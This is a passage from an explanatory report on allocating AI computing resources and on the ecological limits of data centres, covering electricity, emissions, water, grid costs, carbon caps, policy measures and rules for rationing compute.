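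Utility rules would give the team a legal claim. If the provider said it had no free chips, a regulator could check its records and order it to share its chips on equal terms, though the team might get only part of what it wanted. A refusal on safety grounds would be harder to judge, because the provider's evidence might be dangerous to disclose. The regulator would need staff with security clearance. It would also need to rule quickly, because open models tend to match restricted ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months. If a ruling took six months, the team might no longer need access to the restricted model.

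A public programme would probably send the reviewers' comments with its refusal. Its managers have to explain their spending to ministers and auditors, but they seldom have to defend a decision to the applicant. Courts can usually examine whether a committee followed its own rules, but they rarely reconsider the science. Suppose three reviewers give a project 60, 72 and 75 points out of 100, an average of 69, and the programme admits projects that average at least 70. The reviewer who gave 60 misread how many chip-hours the team wanted and would otherwise have given 66, raising the average to 71.

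An appeal limited to factual errors could correct this without repeating the whole review. The programme would have to hold back some computing time to grant successful appeals. Reserving 2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity would provide about 950,000 chip-hours, enough for nine successful appeals of this size.

With open release, the team can download GLM-5.3 without asking anyone, and it can publish its methods for others to repeat. But it still needs chips, which would cost $500,000 at $5 per chip-hour. If the team can't pay, there is no decision for it to appeal.

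If the university already belonged to a pool run by its users, the team could inspect the usage records, ask for a quick hearing and vote to change the rule that kept it out. However, the members deciding the case might want the same chips. Members of a neighbouring pool could hear the appeal instead, since they would gain nothing from a refusal. A university outside the pool would have no right to a hearing unless the machines' funder had required one as a condition of the grant.

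## How much AI infrastructure can ecological limits allow?

Whoever allocates chips to users must also find electricity, water and metals for the machines. Some people think cleaner power and better chips will let AI keep growing. Others want a fixed cap on what data centres may use or emit. The right level for that cap depends on which ecological limit it is meant to protect.

### Global, regional and material limits

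Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a data centre in Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from one in Malaysia. Global emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a summary of the International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook. The world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the "planetary boundaries" framework in 2009. It sets limits for nine environmental processes, including climate change and freshwater use. Crossing a limit raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible damage. One climate limit is an atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, and the concentration is now above 420. By 2025, scientists using the framework judged that humanity had crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

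The framework does not allot a share to data centres or any other industry. Scientists can help set a total limit, but dividing it among industries is a political choice. To use invented numbers, suppose governments allowed the world's power stations to emit 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Data centres could emit 210 million tonnes if their share matched their 3% of electricity use, or 91 million if it matched the 1.3% of past emissions they had caused.

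Regional limits apply to water basins and power grids. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity but as much as 20 to 30% in some of the places where they cluster. Builders are at work on 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and all but two of these sites lie no more than 65 km from a city of 100,000 people or more, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). A utility can slowly expand a grid, but bringing more water to a dry river basin is much harder.

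Material limits on AI infrastructure currently come mostly from supply chains. China provides 99% of the world's refined gallium, which is used in the electronics that control power inside AI servers. Chip factories also need helium, and Qatar supplied about a third of it until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. A shortage of either element can delay construction for years, even though neither is about to run out.

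Discarded servers add to electronic waste. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of it from 2020 to 2030. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, so AI's share is small, but companies could reduce it considerably by using servers for longer and reusing their components.

### Electricity, emissions and water

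Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA (2026). The agency expects this use to nearly double by 2030 in its central projection (Base Case). The other cases in the table assume slower adoption of AI (Headwinds), greater efficiency, or faster adoption with fewer supply problems (Lift-Off).

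| IEA case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 |

The figures for 2035 are exploratory, and elsewhere in the same report the IEA gives a wider range of 700 to 1,700 TWh. The range for 2030 is narrow because equipment shortages limit growth even in the optimistic case. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. For now, these delays restrict AI's growth more than any environmental rule does.

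The IEA reports electricity use separately for AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised chips, but does not measure AI's share directly. These centres' electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. This implies that they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of the data-centre total, and will use about half in 2030. These figures only approximate AI's share, since ordinary data centres also run some AI.

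Companies disclose too little about their electricity use for the IEA to simply add it up, so the agency estimates how many servers manufacturers have shipped and how much power each draws, then adds an allowance for cooling and other equipment. It had to infer the electricity use of Amazon's cloud division from figures on water.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows almost 2.5-fold over the same period, so their emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about a fifth.

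Estimates of water use vary even more. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres worldwide consumed about 560 billion litres a year, most of it in supplying their electricity, and expected about 1,200 billion by 2030. Yet the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that electricity for American data centres alone accounted for roughly 800 billion litres in 2023. That figure is high partly because it includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. The laboratory estimated direct use at American sites to be only about 66 billion litres. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share of water use, but if it matched AI's share of electricity use, it would be just under a third.

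### A one-gigawatt site under a carbon cap

A 1-gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity on average uses about 7.0 TWh of electricity a year (1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). If each kilowatt-hour causes 350 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, the annual total is 2.45 million tonnes. Under a cap of 1 million tonnes a year, the site could use only about 41% of that electricity unless it found cleaner power.

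| Power supply | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Emissions at full use | Use allowed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on site, 40% efficient | About 500 | 3.5 million tonnes | 29% |
| Grid power | 350 | 2.45 million tonnes | 41% |
| Half grid, half carbon-free | 175 | 1.23 million tonnes | 82% |
| 40% grid, 60% carbon-free | 140 | 0.98 million tonnes | 100% |

According to the IEA, a leading AI data centre of this size costs $40 to $50 billion, including its chips. Leaving 59% of it idle would waste $24 billion or more, so the operator would have a strong incentive to buy cleaner power. A carbon cap can therefore change where the electricity comes from without reducing the amount of computing.

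The assumed load is higher than the average for data centres, which draw 48% of their installed capacity. At that average, the site would use 4.2 TWh and could run at 68% of its normal level under the same cap on grid power.

The carbon calculation also leaves out water. If cooling evaporated one litre for every kilowatt-hour, the site would consume 7 billion litres a year, or about 19 million a day, enough to supply a town of nearly 130,000 people at 150 litres each. Dry cooling would save most of this water but use more electricity, so limiting water use to protect the local river can make a carbon target harder to meet.

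### Why efficiency may not reduce total use

Suppose an AI service answers 100 queries a day at 1 watt-hour each. Its engineers halve the energy per query, and the lower cost attracts enough users to triple the number of queries. The service now uses 150 watt-hours a day (300 × 0.5), up from 100. If queries had only doubled, its energy use would have stayed the same.

This is a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use and so cancels some or all of the saving. When total energy use rises, as here, economists call it the Jevons paradox. However, a rise in the total does not by itself prove that the rebound was large. If queries would have doubled anyway, the service would have used 200 watt-hours without the improvement. The improvement should then have saved 100 watt-hours, but it saved only 50 because the extra queries it led to used the other 50.

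The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. Even at an average of 1 watt-hour, 10 billion queries a day would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now.

Newer uses of AI can need far more energy. The IEA estimates that chips use about 50 watt-hours when an AI agent works through a multi-step task, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 for a text answer, though its figure for agents is good only to an order of magnitude. At 50 watt-hours each, ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year. Companies that disclose the energy used by an average query have not said how much of their planned capacity will go to agents, video or training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the growth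 is a rebound from cheaper queries and how much comes from tasks that AI could not do before.

### The argument for growth with clean supply

Those who favour expansion point out that data centres account for a modest share of the growth in electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that world electricity use was 28,200 TWh in 2025 and should reach 33,600 TWh by 2030. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres cause less than a tenth of this growth. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, roughly eleven times the yearly growth in data-centre demand.

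Technology companies also help pay for clean power. In 2025 they signed about 40% of companies' long-term contracts for renewable electricity. Their support for small nuclear reactors could make that technology cheaper for others, though the first of these projects will not start until around 2030. OpenAI (2025) treated scarce electricity as a reason to build more power stations, and proposed to the American government a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year.

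AI can save energy elsewhere too, for example by controlling factories and buildings better. The IEA thinks known uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about three times what data centres would consume in the Base Case. These savings depend on widespread adoption, but Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is adopting these tools too slowly. Faster economic growth from AI could add 6 to 19 exajoules to energy demand. The IEA does not combine these estimates into a net effect because they differ so much in scope and certainty.

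The comparison with renewables is also weak because total electricity demand should grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, slightly more than renewable output will. A wind farm that supplies a new data centre therefore can't replace a coal plant. If data centres stopped growing and the clean power replaced coal instead, each year's 92 TWh would avoid close to 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

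### The argument for absolute caps

Supporters of caps argue that total use affects the atmosphere and river basins, regardless of how much energy each query uses. Crowcroft and colleagues want the law to keep AI's development within the bounds of responsible energy use and citizens' access to AI. Garrido-Merchán argues that a community should govern computing's energy use and carbon emissions, rather than treat them only as a side effect with a price.

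A carbon price may do little to restrain AI. Suppose a chip and its share of the cooling draw 2 kilowatts from a grid with emissions of 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour. They would cause 0.7 kg of emissions an hour. If the chip rents for $5 an hour, a carbon price of $100 a tonne would add 7 cents to the hourly rent, and even $1,000 a tonne would add only 70 cents. AI companies could therefore outbid many other users of electricity, and a steelworks might close before a data centre cut its electricity use.

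If a country caps only data centres, companies may build them in another country with dirtier power, which could raise global emissions. A cap on all power stations, like the one in the European Union's emissions trading system, lets data centres grow only if other emitters cut back. That protects the climate better than a separate limit for each industry, but it doesn't settle whether AI should have first claim on the remaining emissions.

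The wider cap is therefore the better way to limit carbon where a government is willing to enforce it. Water needs local limits, because saving water in one basin does not refill another.

### Who pays for new grid capacity

A utility usually recovers the cost of lines and substations through its customers' bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for it. The 1-gigawatt site would add 7 TWh. The grid may have room for it, or the utility may need upgrades that cost another $500 million a year. (The costs are invented.)

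| Situation | Grid charge for other customers, per kWh |
|---|---|
| No data centre | 5.0 cents |
| The site opens and needs no upgrades | 3.7 cents |
| The site opens and all customers share the cost of upgrades | 5.6 cents |
| The site opens and pays for the upgrades itself | 3.7 cents |
| The utility builds the upgrades, but the site never opens | 7.5 cents |

The IEA finds that data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. Much depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and how regulators divide the costs. An operator's promise to pay for grid upgrades also needs a guarantee that covers cancelled projects. Even then, the data centre buys electricity in the same market as everyone else, so its demand can push up the price of the power itself.

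Companies began to make such promises in January 2026. Microsoft said it would ask regulators for rates that cover the full cost of new power plants and grid upgrades for its AI data centres, and OpenAI made a similar pledge within days, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Anthropic followed in February.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from gas. They then bear most of the cost, but emissions are higher. To match the grid's reliability, a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, because some will be out of service at any time.

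### What governments and companies have tried

Reporting duties are the mildest policy instrument. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. These reports help planners forecast demand but do not reduce it.

Grid-connection rules have more effect. In Texas, connection requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts, so many of these projects will never be built. Grid operators in several places now ask for larger deposits and give priority to projects that are ready.

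Some also offer faster connections to sites that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. If the example site halved its use for 100 hours a year, its annual electricity use would fall by only 0.6%. That could save the region from needing a new power plant, but it would hardly change the site's emissions.

Alberta went further after developers asked for 16 gigawatts, more than the Canadian province's peak demand. Its grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts on new connections. The cap protects grid reliability but does not limit carbon, so a gas-powered site could use the allowance as easily as a solar-powered one.

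The effect of **clean-power requirements** depends on whether regulators match supply with demand by the year or by the hour. Under annual matching, a company can buy as much solar power as it uses in a year and still run on gas at night. Hourly matching requires clean power at the time of use. The IEA finds that matching up to 80% of hours costs about as much as annual matching, while coming close to 100% costs more because it requires storage. If clean power met 80% of the example site's use hour by hour, its emissions would fall to about 490,000 tonnes, well below the cap. Google and Microsoft aim for hourly matching by 2030. Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must eventually cover at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional Irish renewable power, but the rule is too recent to judge.

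**Moratoria** temporarily stop new projects. Singapore paused them in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 megawatts. Neighbouring Malaysia became the main source of growth in Southeast Asia, where developers have proposed more than 6 gigawatts. Malaysia also offered incentives, so Singapore's pause may explain only part of this growth, but the shift shows how easily investment can move.

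In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that voters approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure in November 2026. Developers still planned to start $160 billion of American data-centre projects in the last quarter of the year, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

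**Company pledges** multiplied as opposition grew. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI repeated its promise to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It also promised:

- financial assurances to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project
- lower power use when demand on the grid is particularly high
- construction plans and noise projections before building starts, and no general secrecy agreements with local officials
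- a published "local compact" for each site, with annual updates and a contact for residents.

OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments binding on all AI companies, which would answer the objection that a company can drop a voluntary promise. OpenAI has also said it will fund water infrastructure at a planned site in Pike County, Ohio, and publish the site's expected water use once the design is final.

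The November pledges that Deutscher describes do not limit OpenAI's total use of energy or water. The company wants to build 10 gigawatts of American capacity by 2029, which at 80% load would use 70 TWh a year, nearly a third of what all American data centres used in 2025. Emissions could still grow even if the pledges protect neighbours from higher bills.

### Rationing compute under a cap

If the example site could not find cleaner power, someone would have to decide who gets the remaining 41% of its computing time. Suppose a chatbot company wants 60% of the site's full capacity and would pay $5 per chip-hour. A hospital group wants 20% and would pay $3, and a university laboratory wants 20% and could pay $1.

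| Rule | Chatbot company | Hospitals | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal terms, in proportion to requests | 24.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Public priority | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal member quotas | 13.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

A company that controls the infrastructure would normally sell to the highest bidder or serve its own products first. Crowcroft and colleagues expect companies to divide access by region and institution, in addition to using price tiers and usage caps. They observe that universities already get faster network routes to some AI services than private users do.

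Public-utility rules could require the owner to cut everyone's share by the same proportion. This prevents favouritism, but it treats a hospital's request like any other. A public body could put health care and research first, as in the table, and would then have to defend that ranking to the chatbot's users.

A pool governed by its users would set quotas, and its members could allow them to be traded. The laboratory might then sell part of its 13.7% to the chatbot company at $5 per chip-hour and spend the money on staff. Under price rationing, the owner would keep that money, though a government that auctioned emission permits could collect some of it for the public.

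Member quotas work best for a water basin or a local grid, because the people who share the resource can meet and inspect the meters. They are less suited to carbon, since a pool could keep to its own quota while companies outside it emitted as much as they liked.

### Open models and total use

Open release has no built-in rule for rationing use. The developer of a closed model could reduce its total use if a government ordered it to, but nobody can do this for an open model because its hosts and private users cannot see how much the others use. If one host stops at its limit, customers can move to another. The falling price of open models also encourages more use.

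Publishing a model saves some energy because other developers need not train a similar one from scratch, but the saving is small compared with the energy used when a model is heavily used. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 5.8 million chip-hours that Mistral used to train Large 4 would take about 12 gigawatt-hours, which the 1-gigawatt site consumes in roughly 15 hours.

A government can still limit the electricity that open models use by regulating data centres instead of models, because a cap on a data centre applies whichever model it runs. The cap would not cover small models on private laptops, but they use little power. Ten million laptops each drawing an extra 50 watts for two hours a day would use about 0.37 TWh a year, around 5% of the example site's consumption. It is harder to deal with hosts that move to a country without a cap, though providers of closed models can move too.
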